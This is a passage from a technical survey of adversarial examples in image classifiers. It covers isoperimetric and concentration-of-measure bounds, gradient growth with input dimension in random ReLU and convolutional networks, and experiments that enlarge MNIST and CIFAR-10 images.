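Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any classifier on this task misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. This distance is largest when the errors form a cap around one pole. One coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the edge of the cap is at a height of about z/√n. In high dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the surface therefore reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are.

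For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, which gives a distance of 0.104 in 500 dimensions and 0.0104 in 50,000. Reducing the error rate increases the distance only a little. To double the distance to 0.21 in 500 dimensions, the classifier would have to make one mistake in about 600,000 points instead of one in 100.

The researchers compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest of which had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever errors were common enough to count, the mean distance to the nearest one was close to the limit. For these networks, the nearby errors follow from making any errors at all and do not indicate a badly shaped boundary. The perfect network in the original paper had no adversarial examples, which contradicts Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' description of the result as holding even for an optimal classifier.

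The limit does not apply to MNIST, where the images vary far more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues drew a flat boundary across the direction in which digits vary most, placed so that 1% of digits fell beyond it. The average digit was 6.59 away from this region in ℓ2 distance, whereas an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average. A 1% error rate on MNIST therefore does not force errors to be as close as they are in practice.

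### Shafahi and colleagues' proof on the sphere

A limit that depends on the error rate cannot apply to a perfect classifier. Shafahi and colleagues instead assumed that no class of images is too tightly packed. They measured packing by the density bound U, the highest probability density of a class relative to the density of points spread evenly over the whole space. A class spread evenly over the whole space has U = 1, and a class spread evenly over a thousandth of it has U = 1,000.

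Their proof starts with a class c whose label the classifier gives to no more than half the sphere. (With two or more classes there is always at least one.) All the other labels together fill at least half the sphere, so call that part the wrong-label region. Now expand the wrong-label region by ε. It covers at least half the sphere, so the isoperimetric inequality applies, and the expanded region must cover at least

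1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. The points left over are the safe ones, which have the label c and are more than ε from any other label. They occupy at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface. Since the density of class c is nowhere more than U times the even density, the probability that a random image of the class is safe is at most U times that share. Every other image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε.

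The proof does not depend on the shape of the boundary or how the classifier was trained. The table gives the share of a class guaranteed to be misclassified or vulnerable at ε = 0.1, a tenth of the sphere's radius.

| n | Class spread over the whole sphere (U = 1) | Class spread over half the sphere (U = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54% | 8.5% |
| 784 | 98.75% | 97.5% |
| 3,072 | all but 1 in 7 million | all but 1 in 4 million |

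In the column for U = 1, the class covers the whole sphere. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the sphere, at least half of the class is misclassified before any attack. Under that limit, a classifier can get the whole class right only if U is 2 or more. The formula is also loose in low dimensions. At n = 64, a half sphere expands to about 79% of the surface, while the formula gives 54%. By n = 784 neither point matters much, and nearly every image in the class is within reach of a wrong label.

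### The cube

Pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, and the shape that expands least within a cube depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting with n independent values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An exact inequality holds for such values. If a set has probability one half, then the set of all points within distance t of it has probability at least Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the chance that a single value is below t.

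They then replaced each value with its percentile, which turns the bell curve into an even spread from 0 to 1. The bell curve is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, high, so this replacement shrinks every distance to 0.4 times its original length or less. A step of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as a step of √(2π)·ε among the original values. Using a standard estimate for the tail of the bell curve, they could show that the share of a class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

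1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified the 2π in the theorem's printed exponent as a mistake, which comes from a missing factor of ½ in the formula for the tail. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the corrected bound is 99.3%. At the same ε, the bound falls to zero when U reaches about 145, so it guarantees nothing for larger U.

The bound doesn't contain n, so for evenly spread images, a change of ℓ2 length 1 is enough at any image size. The change per pixel therefore shrinks as images grow and eventually becomes imperceptible. The classes with independent pixels in the dispute over linear classifiers behaved the same way.

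### Why the ℓ∞ version is weak

For attacks measured in ℓ∞, the formula for the cube is the same as for ℓ2. The guarantee still holds because an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 changes no single value by more than 1. But an ℓ∞ budget of 1 also lets the attacker turn every black pixel white, and the formula doesn't account for this ability to change every value at once. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

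Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets in the cube grow almost as slowly in ℓ∞ as the formula allows, so a better proof could not give a much stronger bound. For example, the cube can be divided in half at mid-grey according to the value of a single pixel. Changing the other pixels doesn't help an attacker, because only that one affects the label. Expanding one half by 8/255 adds only 3% of the cube.

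A tighter version of the formula helps when the classifier gives a label to only a small part of the cube. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, at least one label must cover no more than a thousandth of the cube. To classify that class perfectly, U must be at least 1,000. If U = 1,000, the tighter formula guarantees that about 23% of the class is vulnerable at 8/255. This holds at any image size, so larger images bring no extra risk, unlike in ℓ2, where the same per-pixel change becomes far more powerful as n grows.

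They also proved a result for attacks that change only a few values but can change each by any amount. For evenly spread images, altering about 65 of MNIST's 784 values, or about 900 of ImageNet's 150,528, is enough to reach an error from 99% of the images in a class. The required number grows with the square root of the total number of values, so as a share of the image it falls from 8% for MNIST to 0.6% for ImageNet.

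### Images from a smooth generator

Points spread evenly in a cube look like static, not photographs. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed more realistically that images come from a generator, a function that turns d random numbers from a bell curve into a picture. Many image-generating networks work this way, with d often around 100. They also assumed that the generator is smooth, so that moving its d inputs by a distance t changes the picture by at most L·t.

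The proof moves the problem from pictures to the generator's inputs. A classifier labels each picture and so divides the space of inputs into regions. If no class accounts for more than half the pictures, then for any given class, the inputs that lead to other labels hold at least half of the probability. By the inequality for bell curves, most inputs lie close to that set, and because the generator is smooth, their pictures are also close to a picture with another label. The share of pictures within a distance η of a change of label is at least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2), which is 83% at η = 2L.

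If we scale the pictures so that their average norm matches that of the generator's inputs, a typical picture has a length of about √d, where d is the number of independent ways the generator can vary a picture. A perturbation of 2L is then small relative to the picture when L is much less than √d. With L = 1, it is 20% of the picture's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The number of pixels doesn't affect this ratio, so showing the same scene at a higher resolution wouldn't by itself make it more vulnerable.

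Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound for CIFAR-10 using a generator with d = 100, and compared it with trained networks. The figures below give the size of the perturbation that changes the label for a quarter of images, as a percentage of the typical image norm. The first column of distances allows only changes that produce another image from the generator, and the second allows any change.

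| CIFAR-10 | Error rate | To another generated picture | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for any classifier | – | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The standard networks failed at perturbations about 500 times smaller than the limit, and the adversarially trained one at perturbations about 50 times smaller. If an image's root-mean-square value is about half the brightness scale, a 10% perturbation is around 13/255 per pixel, which people can see. So this theorem doesn't explain why imperceptible perturbations fool networks on CIFAR-10, and it doesn't rule out a much more robust classifier.

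Another theorem in the paper suggests where some of that room is. Any classifier can be modified to find the generated picture nearest to its input and label that picture instead. The modified classifier labels generated pictures as before, but an arbitrary perturbation that changes the label must now be at least half as long as the shortest one that does so by leading to another generated picture. In the table, the standard networks' distances differ by a factor of 20 or more between the two columns, so most of their weakness to arbitrary perturbations is avoidable in principle. The difficulty is finding a good enough generator and searching its outputs for the nearest picture.

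The proof also covers pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of pictures, and no class is too large, the guaranteed share of pictures for which a single perturbation fools both is only 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier. This offers a reason why a perturbation that fools one network can also fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed.

The theorem holds for every classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if only large perturbations can fool people, then photographs cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. Human robustness would therefore be a reason to doubt that natural images meet the conditions under which small perturbations are unavoidable.

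### Starting from a few errors

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalised the two-spheres result to any space with concentration of measure, as long as the classifier already makes some errors. They describe a space by its concentration function α(b), the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of it.

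The proof takes two steps because a small error region fills less than half the space. Suppose the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), and suppose, for contradiction, that at least half of all images are more than b₁ from any error. Expanding this set of images by b₁ covers at least 1 − α(b₁) of the space. The remainder is too small to hold all the errors, so at least one error lies within b₁ of an image in the set, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of all images therefore lie within b₁ of an error. These images form a set large enough for a second expansion, by b₂, which covers all but α(b₂) of the space.

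For images spread evenly over the cube, the bell-curve inequality implies that if the error rate is 1%, at least 99% of images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 1.86 of an error, whatever n is. This distance is equivalent to a change of 17/255 per pixel at MNIST's size, 8.5/255 at CIFAR-10's and 1.2/255 at ImageNet's. If the error rate were one in a million, the ImageNet figure would rise only to 1.9/255.

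Mahloujifar and colleagues list many other spaces that behave like this, including solid balls, bell-curve distributions and lists of independent values of any kind. If we scale distances so that two random points are about 1 apart, the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks as 1/√n. It still shrinks to zero if the classifier's error rate falls as n grows, unless the error rate falls exponentially. But the paper leaves open whether natural images form a concentrated space, and until someone settles that, we can conclude little about photographs from the theorem.

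### Three definitions of success

The proofs use different definitions of an adversarial example. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguished three in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Depending on the definition, an attack that changes an image x to x′ succeeds if the classifier's label for the attacked image, f(x′), differs from its label for the original image, f(x) (changed prediction), from the attacked image's true label, c(x′) (error region), or from the original image's true label, c(x) (corrupted instance).

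Suppose an attacker redraws a 3 until it really is an 8, and a perfect classifier labels it 8. The redrawn image counts as an adversarial example under the first and third definitions but not the second.

| | Images | Classifier | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread on two spheres | Any that makes errors | Error region |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density at most U times even, on a sphere or cube | Any, even a perfect one | Corrupted instance |
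| Fawzi and colleagues | From a smooth generator with d inputs | Any, even a perfect one | Changed prediction |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Any that makes errors | Error region |

The choice affects what the theorems mean. The two that cover perfect classifiers prove that most images are close to a boundary between labels. For a perfect classifier that boundary is the true one, so the attacked image could really belong to the other class, and a person might agree with the classifier. We would not normally call this a failure. The error region theorems guarantee only examples that are real mistakes, but they assume that the classifier already makes some. None of the four shows that a classifier with no errors must make mistakes on slightly altered images.

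### Ways round the guarantees

Shafahi and colleagues list several ways a real classifier could escape their theorems. One is to let it answer "don't know" everywhere except in small, well-separated regions of the cube, so that a small change could no longer turn one ordinary label into another. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful, but in some applications a refusal does less harm than a confident mistake.

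A defender could also shrink or compress images before classifying them. The same per-pixel change has a shorter ℓ2 length on a smaller image. The defense helps only if the smaller images still contain enough detail to identify the classes and U does not rise much.

The theorems prove only that adversarial examples exist, so an attacker with limited computing power might still be unable to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) makes this less likely for artificial data. It builds on earlier work on inputs made up of independent values, and gives attacks whose running time grows only as a power of n, provided the classifier's error rate is not vanishingly small. Gradient attacks on ordinary image classifiers usually find errors easily.

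The most important exception to the guarantee is a class with a large density bound U. Requiring U to stay bounded as images grow is extremely strict. Suppose the images of a class were completely random except that they never used the brightest 1% of the scale. Then U would be (1/0.99)ⁿ, which is already about 2,600 at MNIST's size, well above the limit of 145 for ε = 1. A larger ε restores the guarantee, but it has to grow in proportion to √n, so the per-pixel change needed levels off at about 14/255 for large images instead of shrinking towards zero. The per-pixel change has a floor of this kind for any class whose U grows exponentially with n.

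Shafahi and colleagues also give a weaker theorem, which guarantees an adversarial example for at least one image in any class that fills at least ½·exp(−πε²) of the cube. They note that with ε = √n the theorem covers any class containing a box with sides of 0.043, but √n is the length of the cube's diagonal, so the attacker could replace the image with any other. With ε = 10, the box needs sides of 0.67 for images of MNIST's size and 0.998 for images of ImageNet's.

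If images can vary in only a few ways, they may have no volume in the cube, which makes U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that we can add a little random noise to every pixel and then attack the noisy images, which do have volume. U is then finite but still enormous. Noise of up to 8/255 in either direction spreads a single image over a box with sides of 16/255, so its density is about 16ⁿ times the even density. With U this large, the bound guarantees nothing until the per-pixel change reaches about 240/255, which is nearly the whole range from black to white.

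Whether the cube theorem is relevant to real images therefore depends on how fast U grows with n. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating pixels raises U just enough to cancel the effect of the larger n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later estimated that U is too large in photographs for the bound to apply.

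## Why gradients grow with image size in neural networks, 2018–2025

The theorems based on concentration of measure cover every classifier but rest on doubtful assumptions about images. Another line of research assumes almost nothing about images and looks for the cause in neural networks. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) pointed out that photographs become less evenly spread as they get larger, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other more closely at higher resolution. A sharper picture should also be easier to classify. They reasoned that if networks are still easier to fool on larger images, the cause lies in the networks.

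### From gradients to damage

The argument starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has n entries. Over a short distance, the fast gradient sign method with an ℓ∞ budget of ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those entries. With an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by the budget times the gradient's Euclidean length.

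For an image with n pixels, an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε and an ℓ2 attack with budget ε√n make about the same change per pixel. If the gradient's entries all have a size of about g, either attack raises the loss by about εng. This increase grows with the image unless g shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

### One unit with n inputs

In an untrained network, g shrinks more slowly than that. The initial weights are random with mean zero, and engineers choose their spread so that signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the network. A unit with n inputs adds up n terms with random signs, and the typical size of that sum grows as √n, so engineers give the weights a typical size of 1/√n to compensate.

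If the whole network is a single linear unit with n weights of size about 1/√n, the gradient entries are its weights, and their absolute values sum to about √n. Goodfellow and colleagues instead held the average weight magnitude fixed as n grew, so in their analysis the attacker's influence grew in proportion to n.

With random weights, the typical size of the image's own score, w·x, does not grow with n. It equals the root-mean-square pixel value. If that value is 0.5, the attacker has to shift the score by about 0.5 to change its sign. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, the sum of the absolute weights is about 0.8√n, so the required ℓ∞ change is about 0.5/(0.8√n).

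| Image size | n | Typical gradient entry | Sum of absolute entries | ℓ∞ change that cancels a typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.036 | 22 | 5.7/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 44 | 2.9/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 310 | 0.4/255 |

The change falls below 2/255 when n reaches about 6,400, the size of a 46 × 46 pixel colour image. Changes with random signs would need a strength of about 128/255 at every size. In ℓ2, the attacker needs a change of length 0.5 at every size, which is the length of the image divided by √n.

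### Why the architecture drops out

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the result to deep networks by counting paths. A path runs from one input value through one unit in each layer to an output. In a ReLU network, the gradient of that output with respect to that input is a sum over the paths between them whose units are all switched on, and each path contributes the product of its weights.

They calculated the average square of this sum. Any two paths from the same input use different weights after they separate, and the product of those weights averages to zero, so only the squares of the individual path products remain. The usual initialisation gives each weight entering a unit with k inputs a variance of 2/k, and the unit's ReLU is active half the time. Each unit on a path therefore contributes a factor of 2/k × 1/2, or 1/k, to that path's average square.

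Suppose a network has hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 units. There are 500,000 paths from a pixel to an output, and each contributes 1/n × 1/1,000 × 1/500 to the average squared gradient. The total is 1/n, so a typical entry has a size of 1/√n. Doubling a layer's width doubles the number of paths but halves the contribution of each. (The proof treats the output as if it also had a ReLU. Without one, the total is 2/n, which scales the same way.)

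Convolutional networks, whose units each connect to a small patch, have different numbers of connections, but a random walk gives the same answer. The walk starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing one of each unit's k incoming connections with equal probability. The chance of following a particular path is the product of its 1/k factors, which equals the path's contribution to the average squared gradient. Every walk ends at an input, so the contributions of all the inputs add up to 1. The gradient's average squared length is therefore 1 regardless of depth, width or wiring. If the walk is equally likely to end at any input, each input contributes 1/n.

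The derivation assumes that:

- the weights have an average of zero and the usual variance, are uncorrelated within a layer and are independent between layers;
- each ReLU is on half the time, independently of the weights;
- the network consists of layers that each path crosses at most once;
- every input has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is nearly true of convolutional networks except at the edges of the image.

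Residual networks, such as the ResNets often used for photographs, break the assumption about variance because their shortcuts carry signals past some layers unchanged. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected the same principles to apply to these networks but did not prove it.

Average pooling is an exception that makes the gradient smaller. It replaces a block of *a* values with their mean, so each value gets a fixed weight of 1/*a* instead of a random weight of about 1/√*a*. This shrinks the gradient by a factor of √*a*. If a network reduced the image to a single position purely by averaging, the sum of its absolute gradients at the start of training would not depend on *n*.

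The researchers tested this by training 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each of three designs. One design shrank the image by averaging each block, one by skipping positions, and one by keeping the largest value in each block. The designs were about equally accurate. The averaging networks were the most robust, but less so than the theory predicted. Their gradients were about ten times as large after training as before, so training had undone much of the benefit of averaging.

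### Curvature and large budgets

A first-order analysis assumes that the loss changes linearly between an image and its attacked version, but a ReLU network's gradient can change many times between the two. The attack is less effective than predicted if the gradient weakens and more effective if it strengthens. This gap between prediction and result can be larger when the perturbation budget is larger.

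Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the approximation on CIFAR-10 networks trained with several defenses at various strengths. The share of images that an attack could fool rose steadily with the sum of the absolute gradients, in nearly the same way for every training method. Five attacks, some single-step and some iterative, had different success rates but similar curves. This is good evidence that gradients explain much of the vulnerability to small changes. However, the experiment limited perturbations to 1.3/255, about a sixth of the usual limit, so it is weaker evidence about how adversarially trained networks fail under larger perturbations.

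An image's distance from an error depends on how far the correct class is ahead, divided by how fast an attacker can reduce that lead. Gradient size alone doesn't determine this distance, because multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten makes their gradients ten times as large without changing any label. For an untrained network, both the lead and the rate at which an attacker can reduce it can be calculated.

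### Proofs for networks with random weights

Several groups have used this to prove that untrained networks have adversarial examples, without relying on a first-order approximation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a simple outline of such a proof. Suppose the sign of a network's output determines the label, and the output for an image has absolute value at most a. Suppose also that the gradient at that image has length at least C and changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient is then at least 2C/3 long throughout that region. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

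If the image is scaled to a length of √n, then a and C do not depend on n. The perturbation's length is therefore about a constant times 1/√n of the image's length. The factor 1/√n is 3.6% at MNIST's size and 0.26% at ImageNet's, and the proofs usually leave the constant unspecified. The main difficulty in the proofs is bounding how much the gradient changes near the image.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for most fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, provided the depth is fixed and each layer is much narrower than the one before. The perturbation's length is 1/√n of the image's length, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of input values. The proof shows that the gradient cannot become short near the image, though it does not show that the gradient stays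 nearly constant. A random matrix with many more inputs than outputs can produce any small output from a small input, even after a fixed share of its columns are deleted, which is the effect of switching off ReLU units. The gradient is a product of such matrices, so its length stays above a fixed minimum everywhere near the image, and an attacker who keeps following it will change the sign of the network's output.

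Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of images, even if a robust classifier exists. They considered the case where one does exist more interesting, because people perform the same tasks without being fooled. They also trained small networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with the images scaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, they found a misclassified image within a few units of the original, or roughly a tenth of the image's length. The experiment used only one image size, so it could not test the dependence on n.

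In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues removed the requirement that layers get narrower, but only for two-layer networks. They proved that the network is nearly linear around the image, so one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example, again with a perturbation of about 1/√n of the image's length.

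*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to any fixed depth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the perturbation is at most c√(log(1/δ)/n) times the image's length, where c grows exponentially with depth. The proof writes the difference between the gradients at two nearby images as a sum with one term for each layer. Each term depends on which units switch on or off between the two images, and the proof bounds it for all nearby images at once. The narrowest earlier layer limits how many directions the signal can vary in, and so how many cases the proof has to cover.

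The result requires the narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, to be wider than the logarithm of the widest layer's width raised to a power. In the proof, that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers. For a network with one hidden layer and a widest layer of 1,000 units, the minimum width is around 10²⁰¹, even if the unspecified constant in the formula is only 1. The theorem therefore describes networks as they become extremely large and gives no guarantee for networks of realistic size.

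Bartlett and colleagues also showed why depth has to be limited. If a random network has at least n³ sufficiently wide layers, its output is almost the same for all images of equal length. Small perturbations then can't change the output's sign, but the network is also useless for classification. For MNIST images, n³ is about 480 million layers. Bartlett and colleagues left open how sensitivity changes with depth between these extremes.

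The earlier proof for two-layer ReLU networks allowed at most exp(n^0.24) hidden units, which left open the possibility that extremely wide networks are more robust. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed this limit and allowed almost any activation function. For two-layer networks, the perturbation's length is the image's length divided by √n, times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

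In Montanari and Wu's proof, the direction of attack depends on the same random weights as the network's output, which makes the two hard to analyse together. They therefore separate the weights into a part that determines how each hidden unit responds to the image and a part at right angles to the image. The second part is independent of the first, so they can treat it as freshly drawn. This shows that the gradient is close to a list of n independent random numbers with little relation to the image, and lets them calculate the outputs before and after the attack step together. They only need the network to be nearly linear along this one direction, not in the whole neighbourhood. They note that concentration of measure can explain why adversarial examples are common but not why a simple gradient attack finds them so easily.

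### Convolutional networks

These proofs cover fully connected networks, which people don't normally use for images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, if they have enough channels (values at each position). For activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), only the first layer has to be convolutional and random.

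The proof uses concentration of measure again, but applies it to rotations instead of images. It treats the channels at each position as a vector and rotates all these vectors in the same way. Random first-layer weights have no preferred orientation, so the original image is as likely to be near a boundary as a randomly rotated version. With the symmetric activation functions, half the rotated versions get each label. With many channels, almost every rotation is close to both halves, so the original image is too. The proof does not show how to find the adversarial example.

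The bound depends on the number of channels, c, and not directly on n. For a 95% guarantee, the perturbation is at most 10.9/√(c − 2) times the image's length, and for some images the bound is smaller by a factor of up to √c. Guaranteeing a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length therefore requires between about 110 and 11,800 channels, depending on the image. A colour photograph has three, and three-dimensional rotations are not concentrated enough to give a useful bound, however many pixels the image has.

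Daniely and Mehalel reduced the perturbation to the order of 1/√n of the image's length, where n is the number of input values, and showed that a single gradient step finds it with a probability of at least 95%. This scaling is essentially the best possible, since even a random linear function needs a perturbation of that order. Their central step relies on convolutions acting on each spatial frequency separately, which let them split a huge matrix into small blocks and limit how much each block stretches its input.

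The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and the number of channels must not increase too much between layers. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Colour photographs have three channels at any size, so sufficiently large ones fail this condition.

Experiments suggest that the scaling holds beyond the cases the proofs cover. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on untrained fully connected networks, simple convolutional networks and LeNet, an early convolutional network for digits. For each input size, the experiments used 200 random networks and attacked each at ten points. The median distance to an adversarial example, relative to the norm of the input, fell as 1/√n in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

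### From random to trained weights

A theorem about networks with random weights does not establish the same result for trained networks. An untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so an adversarial example for it is a change of prediction rather than a mistake about what the picture shows. Training also makes the weights depend on the images, which violates the independence assumption in all these proofs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail after training and rely on experiments for trained networks, whose gradients still grew as √n on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

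Training could cancel the effect of growing gradients, as in Tanay and Griffin's example of enlarged digits. If the linear classifier's weight vector always has length 1, the sum of its absolute weights grows as the square root of the number of pixels, just as for random weights. But trained weights match the images, so a typical digit's score grows equally fast. Growing gradients make larger images easier to attack only if the correct class's lead in score grows more slowly than the gradients do.

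Montanari and Wu describe a 2022 result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir on two-layer ReLU networks trained until they classify every training image correctly. These networks are provably not robust if the number of training images is at most √n, where n is the number of input values per image. This limit is 28 images at MNIST's image size and 388 at ImageNet's, far below the 60,000 and more than one million images in the actual training sets.

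The newer theorems for convolutional networks still assume random weights. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues called it an open question whether the effect of input size comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry combined with the distribution of images, or from network architecture.

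## Resizing MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2018–2020

Resizing a dataset's images changes the number of pixels but keeps the pictures the same, so it can separate the effect of image size from the effect of the pictures themselves. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found a clear difference between datasets, with the perturbations that fooled MNIST classifiers being larger and more visible than those that fooled ImageNet classifiers. But a comparison like this can't separate the two effects, because the datasets differ in both the size and the content of their images.

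Four groups resized images and trained a new network at each size. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10, both by copying pixels. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) and *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) used interpolation and tested small images as well as large ones.

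| | Images | Widths in pixels | Change to the network | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | MNIST | 28, 56, 112 | larger fully connected layer | PGD, a range of ℓ2 budgets |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32, 64, 128, 256 | filters spread over more pixels | PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 0.2/255 |
| Sun and colleagues | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | several | similar networks for each dataset | FGSM, RAND+FGSM, PGD, CW |
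| Pan and Zufelt | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 14, 28, 56 | pooling that adapts to the image size | FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 |
| Pan and Zufelt | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 16, 32, 64 | pooling that adapts to the image size | the same |

SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and RAND+FGSM adds a random step before it. BIM is PGD without the random start. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a short ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool takes several steps towards the nearest decision boundary, treating the network as linear at each step.

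### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues replaced each pixel of a digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2 the digit is 56×56 and n is 3,136, and with b = 4 it is 112×112 and n is 12,544.

With standard training, the networks for larger digits were much easier to fool. The researchers compared the networks at equal ℓ2 budgets, which understates the difference per pixel. A perturbation of length 1.5, spread evenly, changes each pixel by 13.7/255 at the original size, 6.8/255 at 56×56 and 3.4/255 at 112×112. The networks for larger images tolerated shorter perturbations, so the per-pixel change they tolerated fell by more than a factor of four from the smallest images to the largest. The calculation for random weights predicts that the tolerated length stays constant as images grow, so these trained networks scaled worse than untrained ones should.

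Adversarial training reversed the trend in ℓ2. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the share of fooled images against the ℓ2 budget, and the curve doubled in width each time the digits were enlarged, from 28×28 to 56×56 and then to 112×112. An attacker therefore needed about the same per-pixel change at all three sizes.

### Why the unavoidable budget grows with the width

Shafahi and colleagues proved that the limit on how robust any classifier can be scales in the same way. If, for every classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of images have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, then for every classifier of digits enlarged by a factor b, at least the same share have one within bε. The converse is also true.

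To prove the first part, take any classifier F for large images. We can use it on small images if we first enlarge them by copying pixels. By assumption, this combination fails on a share p of the small digits within a distance ε. Enlarging an attacked digit enlarges its perturbation too, so each change appears b² times. The sum of the squared changes grows by a factor of b², and its square root, the length of the perturbation, grows by a factor of b. F therefore fails on a share p of the enlarged digits within a distance bε.

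For the converse, any classifier f for small images can be used on large ones by first averaging each b × b block. By assumption, the combined classifier fails on a share p of the large digits under perturbations of length at most bε. The square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares, so averaging a block reduces its contribution to the squared length of the perturbation by a factor of at least b². The length of the whole perturbation therefore falls to at most ε, and f fails on the same share of the small digits within that distance.

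The large image has b² times as many values, so √n also grows by a factor of b and the per-pixel change stays the same. By the same argument, an ℓ∞ budget is equal at every size, because neither copying nor averaging can increase the largest change to any value.

As stated, the theorem also covers a classifier that labels every image a 3. No attacker can fool it on a 3, so p would have to be zero for that class. But copying and averaging leave the labels of clean digits unchanged, so the proof still works if we consider only classifiers with a given accuracy on each class.

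Shafahi and colleagues' explanation, that a rising density bound U cancels the effect of the larger n, is only a heuristic, because U is infinite for images made of identical blocks and the proof doesn't use it.

By the converse, putting an averaging step in front of a 28×28 classifier gives a 112×112 classifier that is exactly as accurate on enlarged digits and withstands perturbations four times as long. The standard networks in the experiment did not learn anything equivalent, so their extra weakness at larger sizes comes from how they learned or from their design, and is avoidable.

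Shafahi and colleagues suspected that their adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit for MNIST. They pointed to the doubling of the curves and the networks' abrupt change from robust to vulnerable at a critical budget, both of which their theorems predict. Neither is strong evidence, because a mediocre 28×28 classifier with an averaging step in front would show the same doubling, and a network trained against one budget may withstand attacks up to roughly that budget and fail quickly beyond it.

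### Enlarged thumbnails

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images much further, up to 256×256 pixels. At that size, each image had 196,608 values, more than a standard ImageNet input. They also took more care to keep the networks comparable. A convolutional layer applies a small filter at each position in the image. A filter of fixed size covers a smaller fraction of a larger image, so they spaced each filter's inputs 2, 4 or 8 pixels apart on the larger images. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters.

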